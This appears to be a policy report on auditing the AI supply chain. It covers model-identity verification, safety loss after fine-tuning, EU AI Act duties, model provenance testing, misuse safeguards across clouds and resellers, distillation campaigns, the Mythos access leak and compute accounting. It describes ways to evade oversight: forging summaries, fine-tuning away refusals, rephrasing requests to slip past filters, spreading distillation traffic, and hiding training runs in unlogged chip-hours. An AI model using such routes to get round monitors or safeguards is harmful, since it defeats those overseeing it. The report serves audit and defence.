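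The first fault began on 5 August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer documents. It affected 0.8 percent of requests at first. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. The peak was 0.18 percent on Bedrock, and the fault affected fewer than 0.0004 percent of requests on Vertex AI.

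The second fault, from 25 August, sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, which Anthropic introduced at about the same time, came from software that could discard the most likely next word. Neither affected Bedrock or Vertex AI.

Customers could easily notice Thai characters in an English sentence, and some had complained by early August that Claude seemed worse at programming. But they could not tell whether the cause was a fault, bad luck or a deliberate attempt to save money. Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of demand, and customers had no way to check.

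A statistical test would probably have missed the first fault in its early weeks, when it affected 0.8 percent of requests and a sample of 250 would have contained about two bad answers. During the worst hour, a sample of that size would have contained about 40, and a customer who also had a Vertex AI account could have compared them with nearly clean answers from there. But few customers would have run such a test in that hour. Anthropic also noted that follow-up messages tended to go to the same faulty server, so a tester who sent every request in one conversation might have received only good answers or only bad ones.

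Anthropic was slow to diagnose the faults despite having full access to its own systems. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to customers' conversations, which made the faults harder to reproduce. Symptoms also differed between platforms, which added to the confusion. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, after complaints had increased, and says users' reports helped it isolate the faults.

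According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its public status page, the company had found the causes by 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began. It published the full account five days later. The account is unusually detailed, but Anthropic chose what to include, and no customer could confirm the percentages. Anyone who had kept answers from several channels could check part of the comparison with Bedrock and Vertex AI, which is the main reason that comparison is useful.

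### Evidence that a sole seller could provide

A developer that doesn't sell through other companies could still let an auditor check which model is answering. One method uses reasoning summaries, the short explanations that some services show alongside an answer. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an auditor registers each model in advance and assigns it a secret list of about 30 percent of its tokens. The auditor also trains a small add-on that makes the model favour those tokens when it writes a summary.

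Later, the auditor needs only the secret key, the advertised model's name and the summary. The auditor counts how many of the summary's tokens are on that model's list and calculates how far the count is from its usual value. If a different model wrote the summary, the count will usually be too low.

In tests on four small open-weight models, the method detected between 97.5 and 100 percent of substituted summaries on average, depending on the subject, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Shuffling sentences or deleting words made almost no difference. Translating the summary into another language and back cut the average detection rate to 79 percent on mathematics problems. Forgery was a more serious weakness, since in the worst case a provider that trained a substitute model on genuine summaries fooled the auditor 63 percent of the time.

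This would give customers of a closed model evidence they lack today, without revealing its weights. However, the developer has to cooperate during registration and use the add-on when it writes summaries. The test also covers only the summary, so a developer could have a cheap model write the answer and the registered model write the summary without the auditor noticing. Showing that the same model wrote both would take further evidence from the machines themselves, such as hardware attestation.

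## Who answers for a model after another firm fine-tunes it

A host that runs Moonshot's Kimi unchanged should pass an identity test, but a host that runs a fine-tuned copy should not, because fine-tuning is meant to change the model's answers. A customer who buys the fine-tuned model needs to know whether the original developer's safety tests still apply and, if not, which firm has to run new ones.

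### Two routes to a fine-tuned model

Suppose a software vendor offers our insurer a tool that ranks job applicants. The vendor plans to build it by fine-tuning a general model on 5,000 past hiring decisions.

A vendor can fine-tune a model through the developer's own service. The vendor uploads its examples, the developer trains the model on computers it controls, and the vendor uses the changed model through the API without holding the weights. The developer can keep the examples, training records and later requests, and can repeat its safety tests on the changed model. An auditor could therefore get nearly all the evidence from one firm, as with an integrated stack.

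The developer can also screen the examples before training. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), filters can catch openly harmful examples but usually miss harmless-looking ones that weaken a model's safety training. A developer could therefore truthfully claim that it screens every upload and still host an unsafe model.

The vendor could instead download published weights and fine-tune them on machines it owns or rents. It would then hold the training examples, the training records and the changed weights. The original developer would have none of these and might not know the changed model exists. But an auditor with access to the changed model could compare it with the public original by running both.

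| Evidence | Developer's fine-tuning service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Developer and vendor | Vendor |
| Record of the training run | Developer | Vendor, or the platform it rents |
| Changed weights | Developer | Vendor |
| Original weights for comparison | Developer | Anyone |
| Requests and answers after release | Developer and vendor | Vendor or its host |

When a vendor fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, it may be unclear which firm modified the model, since the vendor chose the examples and the developer ran the training. The European Commission (2025) would decide this case by case and suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor.

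### How ordinary fine-tuning affects safety

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the examples contain nothing harmful. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) credits this finding to Qi and colleagues. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes the effect both in Meta's Llama 2 7B, whose weights are public, and in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only through OpenAI. Refusals of harmful requests dropped sharply within five training steps.

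*Unforgotten Safety* fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, on school mathematics problems, on judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, and on computer code. Both models complied with harmful requests more often afterwards, and more often still when the training data included some harmful examples.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) measured a larger effect. It started with models that gave no harmful answers on HEx-PHI, a standard set of harmful requests, and fine-tuned them on 100 ordinary examples of following instructions. Afterwards, more than 52 percent of the harmful requests succeeded, even with the examples that conflicted least with the models' safety training. The experiment adjusted all of each model's weights, whereas many vendors adjust only a small part, so the figure does not predict what will happen to a particular product.

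Ordinary quality checks can miss the safety damage that fine-tuning causes. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, found that fine-tuned models often followed instructions as well as before, or better, and made equally good pictures, even though they had begun producing harmful output again. Our vendor might confirm that its tool ranks applicants well and never learn that the underlying model will now help a user write a threatening letter.

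The vendor also cannot rely on a good result early in training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* describes models that stay stable for several steps and then fail quickly. How much safety a model loses depends heavily on the task, so a vendor's experience with one set of examples may not apply to the next.

A tester needs few requests to detect a large loss of safety after fine-tuning. If a model answers 52 percent of harmful requests, the chance that it refuses ten in a row is 0.48^10, or less than one in a thousand. But a tester would need about 300 requests to have a 95 percent chance of catching a model that answers only one harmful request in 100. Both calculations assume that the answers are independent and that the test requests resemble the ones real users would send.

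### Which of the developer's test results still apply

Test results about refusals should no longer count once anyone fine-tunes the model, even lightly. The same is probably true of results about other learned behaviour, such as bias. Someone has to repeat these tests on the fine-tuned model.

Results about dangerous abilities last longer when they show that the model has the ability. If the original model could write working malicious software, an auditor should assume that the fine-tuned one can too. A finding that the original could not is reassuring only if the fine-tuning was brief and on an unrelated subject, because a vendor that trains a model heavily on programming may give it abilities that the developer never tested.

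The developer's statements about its own training, such as how much computing it used and where its data came from, remain true but cover only part of the fine-tuned model's history. Filters that run outside the model still work if requests pass through them, as they usually do when the developer hosts the fine-tuned model. A vendor that runs downloaded weights has to install its own filters.

### What the EU requires of the original developer

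The EU AI Act assigns duties to the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the firm that develops the model and offers it under its own name. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic calculations, and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these models, a provider must give documentation to firms that build on the model, without waiting for them to ask. This must cover the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses and technical specifications, what a firm needs to integrate it, and the type and origin of the training and testing data. The provider must also keep a fuller file for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must keep both sets of documents up to date.

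Developers that publish their weights under a genuinely free licence are exempt from both documentation duties. The exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A vendor that builds on a smaller open model may therefore receive only what the developer chose to publish.

### When the modifier becomes a provider

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a firm that modifies another firm's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is further training that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

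A firm above that threshold has to document only its own modification, including its new training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the firm also takes on the duties for such models, including safety evaluations and incident reports. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk.

However, the amount of computing used for fine-tuning is a poor guide to whether safety behaviour has changed. Suppose a developer trains a model on 2 trillion tokens, and a vendor fine-tunes it on 100 examples of 300 tokens each, going through them five times. The vendor's training covers 150,000 tokens. Computing grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens for a given model, so the fine-tuning uses about one thirteen-millionth of the original amount, far below a third. Yet in *When Safety Routing Breaks*,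 a similar number of examples was enough to undo most refusals.

The Commission has reasons for setting a high threshold. Thousands of small firms adapt models, and few could document a general-purpose model or test it for systemic risk. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold, but expects more to do so as firms spend more on them. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

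### A vendor just below the threshold

Suppose a developer used 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train the model that our vendor chose, so the threshold for becoming a provider is 1 × 10^24 FLOP. The vendor downloads the weights and trains them on a huge collection of employment records, using 9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 30 percent of the compute used for the original training. Under the guidelines, the vendor does not become a provider of the model, so it need not document the new data for the AI Office or publish a summary of it.

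The original developer has never seen the fine-tuning data. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, infers that responsibility for another firm's modification below the threshold stays with the original provider. There may be an exception if the vendor sells the changed model under its own name or trademark. Orrick warns that the EU AI Act's aim of transparency could fail if nobody in the chain updates the documentation.

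The outcome also depends on whether the vendor knows or can estimate how much computing the developer used. If it cannot, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold, which for a model without systemic risk is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. The vendor's training used 27 times that amount, so the vendor would be a provider after all. A vendor that wants to avoid the duties therefore has a reason to find out the developer's figure, and a developer that keeps it secret can leave its customers with duties they would otherwise avoid.

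Our vendor owes no documentation for fine-tuning with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, even though a firm that used the same amount to train a general-purpose model from scratch would normally owe full documentation. That amount is well above the 10^23 threshold for models trained from scratch.

The Act's rules on finished AI systems may fill part of the gap. The vendor sells a system as well as a modified model, and *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, says duties may apply at both levels. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes draft Commission guidance under which a tool that filters and ranks job applicants is high-risk if its scores are the main input to the decision. The vendor would then have duties for the tool whatever its share of computing, though these can sometimes pass to a distributor, an importer or the firm using the system. But a fine-tuned model that only helps programmers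 write code would probably not be high-risk, so the gap would remain.

### What changed in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July to delay the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Rules for hiring tools and similar systems will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Mayer Brown says the rules will cover a system already in service on those dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that sells its hiring tool in 2026 and does not change its design may therefore avoid them.

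The AI Office is still writing guidance on how firms along the value chain should share responsibility and what counts as a substantial modification, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by the Brussels think tank CERRE.

The rules on general-purpose models are further along. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of these models on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* explains that the office had previously relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to continue them. Firms that build on a model can now complain to the AI Office if the provider's documentation is inadequate, according to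 Gao's (2026) *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The Omnibus also amended Article 75 of the EU AI Act so that the AI Office alone supervises an AI system if the same company or group developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. There are exceptions, including AI systems related to products under certain EU safety laws. If Google built a hiring tool on Gemini, the AI Office would normally oversee both the tool and the model. If our vendor built one on another company's model, the AI Office would oversee the model's developer, and a national authority would oversee the vendor.

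Having one supervisor makes it easier to follow a problem from the product back to the training data. National authorities are also less prepared, since only eight member states had told the Commission about their single point of contact by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to Gao. But a national authority that suspects an integrated firm has to ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office can take up to four months to say whether it will use its powers.

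### Composer 2 and its unnamed base

In March 2026, the coding company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, a developer who posts as Fynn found an internal label referring to Kimi in responses from Cursor's API. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits the discovery to Kimi employees who examined the model.

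Cursor confirmed the connection within days. Its vice president Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing used to build the final model went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, 2026). Co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that the launch post should have mentioned Kimi and promised to be clearer about the origins of future models. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) and said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership.

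If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor used about three times as much computing as Moonshot had, or about nine times the Commission's threshold of one-third. Cursor would therefore count as a provider in the EU if it offers Composer 2 there and the model is general enough to fall under the rules. It would then have to summarise the data it used for the modification. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on those summaries, the summary should also make clear the name of the modified model, which most naturally means the one Cursor started from. If Cursor had used only a quarter as much computing as Moonshot, the guidelines would not have required a summary.

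Safety tests of Kimi K2.5 would be little guide to how Composer 2 behaves after so much further training. Robinson attributed the difference between the two models' benchmark results to that extra training. Still, knowing the base model matters to customers who want to look up its known weaknesses or whose own rules restrict Chinese models.

The evidence about Composer 2 is spread across several firms. Moonshot has the records of the original training, Cursor knows what data it added, and Fireworks provided the platform for at least part of the later training. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor has published its training recipe and reused it for the next version, Composer 2.5, but has not disclosed the data it added for that version.

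SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) describes a November report by two US House committees, which revealed that Cursor plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. If Cursor replaced Kimi with SpaceX's Grok, one group would own both the model and the application. Customers would know whom to hold responsible, and the AI Office could supervise both layers. But outsiders could no longer compare Cursor's model with a public original unless SpaceX published the weights of the underlying Grok model.

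### Testing a model's descent

Fynn's discovery depended on a label that Cursor could easily have removed. Researchers have developed statistical tests that look for traces of a parent model in the answers themselves. These tests rely on the fact that fine-tuning usually leaves most of a model's behaviour intact, even when it damages refusals.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares the suspected descendant with its suspected parent and with several unrelated control models, and checks whether it agrees with the parent significantly more often than with the closest control. The test needs these controls because no fixed level of agreement proves descent. All models agree on some answers, and heavier fine-tuning reduces a descendant's similarity to its parent.

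As an invented example, suppose the suspect model matches Kimi's answers on 620 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control's answers on 480. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so the suspect probably descends from Kimi. If the numbers were 500 and 480, the test would be inconclusive, because the suspect might be unrelated to Kimi or the vendor might have trained it so heavily that little of Kimi remained.

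A model's exact wording can change with the prompt or the host's settings, which weakens tests that rely on it. *Stemma* (2026) instead reduces the answers to a limited set of possible decisions and measures whether the suspect model has inherited the parent's pattern of choices. It reports clearer and more consistent results than earlier methods across different model families and types of adaptation.

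The tester first has to guess the parent model and be able to query it, which is easy for Kimi and harder for a model that its developer has withdrawn. A match could also arise because a firm trained its own model on Kimi's answers. For a closed model fine-tuned through the developer's service, the tester can again use the public API as the reference, but only the developer's records can confirm which version the training started from.

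## Misuse safeguards when a model is sold through a cloud or reseller

A model can pass every test before release and still help a criminal afterwards, so some developers promise to apply their deployment controls wherever they sell it. To check that promise, an auditor has to find out which firm holds customers' requests on each sales channel.

Suppose a thief steals our insurer's access key for Claude Fable 5.1, a highly capable Anthropic model, and uses it to ask for help breaking into a hospital's network. The thief calls the job an authorised security test and sends hundreds of slightly different versions of the request, hoping that one will get past the filters. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a similar case, in which criminals stole a company's AI keys from its software suppliers and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

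### Buying from the developer

If the insurer has an account with Anthropic, Anthropic receives the thief's requests, runs the filters and can cancel the key. The filters judge each request as it arrives, but any one version of a request may look harmless. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Since June 2026, the company has therefore required all requests and answers to be stored for 30 days for its "covered models", which it considers capable enough to need extra safeguards. For other Claude models, business customers can still arrange zero data retention, under which the provider stores none of their text.

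Anthropic's employees cannot read the stored text by default. A few approved reviewers can open a conversation, for example after software flags it, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. An auditor could pick 30 flagged conversations and check whether anyone opened them and what happened to the accounts. But Anthropic would supply both the conversations and the log. The insurer's list of requests might be the only outside record, and it would show that the insurer's staff had not sent the requests on its bill.

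### Buying through Amazon Bedrock

On Bedrock, AWS holds the insurer's account and runs the model. AWS says it copies each developer's software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and the developer cannot enter, so developers have no access to logs or customers' text. Anthropic would therefore not see the thief's requests.

AWS looks for misuse itself. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it keeps all Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, analyses it automatically and may have staff read text that the software flags. AWS can email the insurer for an explanation and suspend its access if nobody replies. For OpenAI's unpublished models, AWS keeps only flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days. It keeps no traffic for Claude Opus 4.8, so if a thief used that model, AWS would have no text to search for a pattern later. This matters because the misuse that Anthropic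 reported between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of copying, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or the related Mythos models.

The arrangement for Fable was different at first. When the model went on sale in June 2026, Bedrock customers had to let AWS send their requests and answers to Anthropic for possible human review (InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026)). Security analysts at Securosis objected that Bedrock without its privacy guarantee was just Anthropic's own service with fewer features. AWS has since replaced that arrangement, and according to its *Data retention*, AWS staff now do the review that Anthropic requires for access, and AWS shares no customer text with developers.

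The change made customers' text more private but left Anthropic without direct evidence about misuse on Bedrock. Anthropic still decides which Claude customers may have zero retention, so it can know who is exempt without knowing how they use the model. An auditor would need AWS's records to check a claim by Anthropic that it monitors every channel.

Anyone with a Bedrock account can check whether Fable 5.1 requires storage. AWS lets customers set their accounts to zero retention, then blocks their requests to any model that requires storage. An auditor could choose that setting, send a request to Fable 5.1 and confirm that it fails. This would not show that anybody examines the stored text. To test that, the auditor could arrange with Anthropic to send a series of suspicious requests from an ordinary-looking account and time how long AWS takes to react.

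Amazon also sells a separate product, Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the stored data as it does for direct customers. An auditor who knows only that the insurer buys Claude from Amazon therefore cannot tell which company has the logs.

### Buying through Google or Microsoft

Google runs its own misuse filters on the AI models in its cloud. According to Google Cloud, if a filter finds something suspicious, Google may keep requests to most models for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read them. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this storage by default, so Google may have the least evidence of misuse by its biggest customers. Google applies stricter rules to models it calls "Advanced AI", including every version of Fable and Mythos. It keeps all requests and answers for up to 30 days, and customers must accept extra terms before using these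 models.

The documents conflict on whether Anthropic can see this text. Google Cloud's August guidance required Fable 5 customers to share it with Anthropic, but according to Anthropic's December guidance, it stays in Google's cloud. Google may have changed its arrangement, as Amazon did, or one of the documents may be out of date. An auditor would have to ask both companies for the current contract and check where the data goes.

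In Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's catalogue of AI models, responsibility for misuse safeguards is divided differently depending on the model. Microsoft says it runs OpenAI's models itself and does not make customers' text available to OpenAI. Its software looks for signs of repeated abuse and may select a sample of a customer's text for review, first by AI and then, if necessary, by Microsoft employees. Microsoft can limit or suspend the customer's account. Some customers have permission to turn off storage and human review, and they can check a setting that confirms storage is off. Software may still check their requests as they arrive.

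Anthropic, by contrast, runs the Claude models that Microsoft sells. For some of them, the customer can choose between Microsoft's machines and Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that when a model runs on Microsoft's machines, any text Anthropic keeps stays there, while filter scores and account identifiers go to Anthropic. Anthropic offers Fable and Mythos only on its own machines. If the thief used Fable 5.1 through Foundry, Anthropic would have the text and Microsoft the billing account.

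### Buying from a reseller

Now suppose the insurer gets Claude through a software company that serves 200 customers from one Bedrock account. AWS sees the thief's requests mixed in with everyone else's and knows only the software company's name. It holds that company responsible for what its users send. If AWS closes the account, all 200 customers lose the service, so AWS has a reason to wait for an explanation. Only the software company can cut off the insurer's key, and it has to notice the problem or hear about it from AWS first.

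Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that its rules for these models "follow the model" onto third-party clouds. But it allows some products built on Claude to offer zero retention to their own business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic. If the software company had such terms and the insurer qualified, there might be no stored copy of the text. Anthropic's usage rules and real-time filters would still apply.

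An older review of six large developers, among them Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, found that none had adopted the protections it recommended for products built by other firms, such as a way for end users to report problems (Center for American Progress' *AI Developers Fail To Shore Up Third-Party Safeguards, CAP Report Says*). Some of those companies have since tightened their rules, but mostly for the firms that hold accounts with them rather than those firms' users.

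| Channel | Knows the customer | Runs the model | Text kept for monitoring | Can cut off the thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 from Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | All, for 30 days, by Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Fable 5.1 on Bedrock | AWS | AWS | All, for up to 30 days, by AWS | AWS |
| Fable 5.1 on Google Cloud | Google | Google | All, for up to 30 days, by Google | Google |
| Fable 5.1 on Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Anthropic | All, for 30 days, by Anthropic | Probably either company |
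| OpenAI models on Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft | A sample of suspicious text, by Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Fable 5.1 from a reseller using Bedrock | Reseller | AWS | As on Bedrock, plus anything the reseller keeps | Reseller (AWS can cut off only the reseller) |

The table leaves out customers with zero retention.

### Keeping text private and still finding misuse

Many customers want the arrangement that gives the developer the least evidence of misuse. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Claude through Foundry because of how the service handles data. Claude had no European processing zone on Foundry, and Anthropic, an American company, handled the text. A German engineer could get OpenAI's models approved much more easily because Microsoft runs them itself. A bank that chooses OpenAI's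 models for this reason protects its clients' records, but OpenAI then cannot see how the bank's staff or someone with a stolen key uses its model.

Anthropic announced a compromise in September 2026 called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can keep the stored requests and answers in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software searches the text for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen passwords or attempts to build cyberweapons, and sends any alerts to the customer. No Anthropic employee has to read anything. More than 100 companies helped design the system, which Anthropic intends to offer for direct sales and through all three clouds (Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*). OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack.

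This would work well against the thief, because the insurer wants to know about a stolen key, but badly if the insurer's own managers were misusing the model, since the alerts would go to them. The stored text would give an auditor evidence Anthropic could not alter, but the auditor would need each customer's permission, and a dishonest customer could delete the text.

Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention. On Bedrock, this exemption lasts until 31 December 2026. An auditor checking Anthropic's 30-day retention rule should ask for a list of exempt customers and their share of traffic, because a policy of "we keep 30 days of data on every platform" could still exclude a large part of the traffic.

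### Copying models through resold accounts

In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The technique is common and legitimate, but Anthropic forbids competitors to distill Claude and does not sell to customers in China. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had exchanged more than 16 million messages with the model. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

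The companies got access through services that resell Claude, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). These services spread requests across Anthropic's API and other firms' clouds, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests.

Anthropic detected the campaigns mainly from its own records. It compared internet addresses, payment methods and the timing of requests, and matched some request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies confirmed seeing the same activity on their platforms. Their corroboration is valuable because Anthropic competes with the firms it accused, but Anthropic did not name the companies that provided it.

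A later campaign was larger. Anthropic told US senators in a letter dated 10 June that people linked to Alibaba's AI laboratory had used about 25,000 accounts, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. They made 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Uren (2026), *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a filter that looked at one account at a time might have found nothing unusual.

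In September, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including these four, of large-scale distillation. The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describes requests sent through developers' APIs, clouds and aggregators, services that pass requests on to many models. Some aggregators automatically hide the user's identity. The companies spread out their requests so that no single firm would see enough to detect the distillation, and switched routes automatically when one was blocked. The agencies advise developers, clouds and aggregators to compare their records.

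Suppose four companies each normally receive about 10,000 requests of a certain type per day, with a standard deviation of 100, and a copying campaign adds 200 requests at each company. If each company raises an alarm at three standard deviations above normal, the chance that at least one of them notices on a given day is about 50 percent. If they add their counts together, the campaign contributes 800 requests to a total with a standard deviation of 200. With the same alarm threshold, the chance of noticing rises to about 84 percent, and there are fewer false alarms.

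The companies would only have to share counts for this, so customers' text could stay private. But they would all have to classify requests the same way, and normal traffic would have to vary independently at each company, because a product launch that raised demand everywhere could look like an attack. An integrated developer that sells only through its own API already has the total count.

Knowing the customer's name does not always help either. Uren, drawing on a study by Zilan Qian, describes a market in which dealers create false identity documents or pay people in poorer countries to complete identity checks. The resellers, known as transfer stations, can charge 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. Some also sell their customers' requests and answers to Chinese developers as training data, or substitute cheaper models, as the earlier audit of unofficial resellers suggested.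 Customers of these services have no privacy and do not get the developer's full protection.

### A restricted model and a contractor

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 40 companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release because of its ability to find security flaws. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a small group on a private Discord channel had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it.

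*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's findings on how the group gained access. The group used the access of one member, who worked for an Anthropic contractor, and guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The group had reportedly not used Mythos for cyberattacks, and it still had access when Bloomberg published.

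Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". According to The Next Web, Anthropic had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that vendor or affected its core systems. Anthropic's statement did not confirm the access, but the group had shown Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which make it hard to doubt.

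The public learned of the case from the intruders' evidence, not from records released by Anthropic or its contractor. Anthropic may have known earlier, but it had evidently not managed to remove the group. An auditor who tested only Anthropic's API and the three clouds would have missed this route, since a contractor's test environment is not a sales channel. The auditor's list should therefore include every place where anyone can send the model a request.

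The security of a restricted release also depends on everyone with access. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. If 3,000 people did, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be 95 percent. An integrated developer that kept the model to itself could give fewer people access, but it might use contractors too.

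### Whether hosts can check one another

Selling through several companies may offset some of these problems. Each host can test a model before offering it, refuse to sell it, and open an ordinary account on a rival's service to test the safeguards there. Hosts that compete with the developer also have a reason to look for faults.

Microsoft already does something like this for fine-tuned models, testing them for harmful answers and classing each as deployable or not. The service records only that verdict, so an auditor could see that a model had passed but not by how much. A host can also restrict a model because of the developer's terms. Microsoft limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 in June 2026 while its lawyers examined Anthropic's new data rules, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. Its concern was privacy, not safety, and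 Foundry now sells the model to customers.

One host's refusal does little to keep an unsafe model off the market. Suppose four hosts each have a 0.5 chance of refusing such a model, independently of the others. There is a 94 percent chance that at least one will refuse but only a 6 percent chance that all four will, and even then the developer could sell the model directly. Refusals therefore help mainly as warnings, which requires hosts to announce them and give reasons. A host with financial ties like Amazon's to Anthropic may prefer to stay quiet.

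Hosts also gain little from policing each other's customers. If AWS closes the thief's account, nothing automatically stops the thief from opening one at Google. An integrated developer can ban someone from all its products at once if those products share one list of accounts. Separate hosts could get closer to that by exchanging identifiers of banned accounts, but privacy law and commercial secrecy would limit what they could share, and a customer banned by mistake at one host could lose access to all of them.

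## Checking claims about training against computing records

Customers, hosts and rivals can test a model that is on sale, but not a model from an undisclosed training run. To check a claim such as "we ran no undisclosed training run above this size", an auditor has to account for the developer's chips and show that they were used for other work.

In compute accounting, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes it, an auditor adds up the computing that the developer has declared, re-runs parts of it to confirm the declarations, and compares the total with what the chips could have done. If the undeclared remainder is too small for a forbidden training run, the developer's claim that it did no such run holds.

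### Counting chip-hours

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and an auditor examines a period of 90 days. The chips could supply at most 216 million chip-hours (100,000 × 24 × 90). Logs show that they were busy 70 percent of the time, or about 151 million chip-hours. The developer's records of its training jobs and of the computing it used to serve customers account for 135 million, leaving 16 million unexplained.

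If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, those hours could have held a run of this size:

16 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 = 2.3 × 10^25 operations

The auditor can therefore accept a claim that the developer hid no run above 10^26 operations in that period, but not the same claim for 10^25. The unexplained hours may be harmless, since engineers run tests and abandon failed jobs without writing much down.

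The answer changes a lot if one of the figures is slightly wrong.

| Assumption | Unexplained chip-hours | Largest hidden run |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 16 million | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Chips busy 65 percent of the time | 5 million | 0.8 × 10^25 |
| Chips busy 75 percent of the time | 27 million | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| Each chip performs 6 × 10^14 useful operations a second | 16 million | 3.5 × 10^25 |
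| Chips logged as idle were also working | 81 million | 1.2 × 10^26 |

The last row shows why the auditor needs evidence about idle time as well as busy time. The auditor should also check the 135 million declared hours, because a developer could record a secret training run as work for customers. The auditor could re-run a sample of the training jobs and compare the serving hours with the number of requests that customers paid for.

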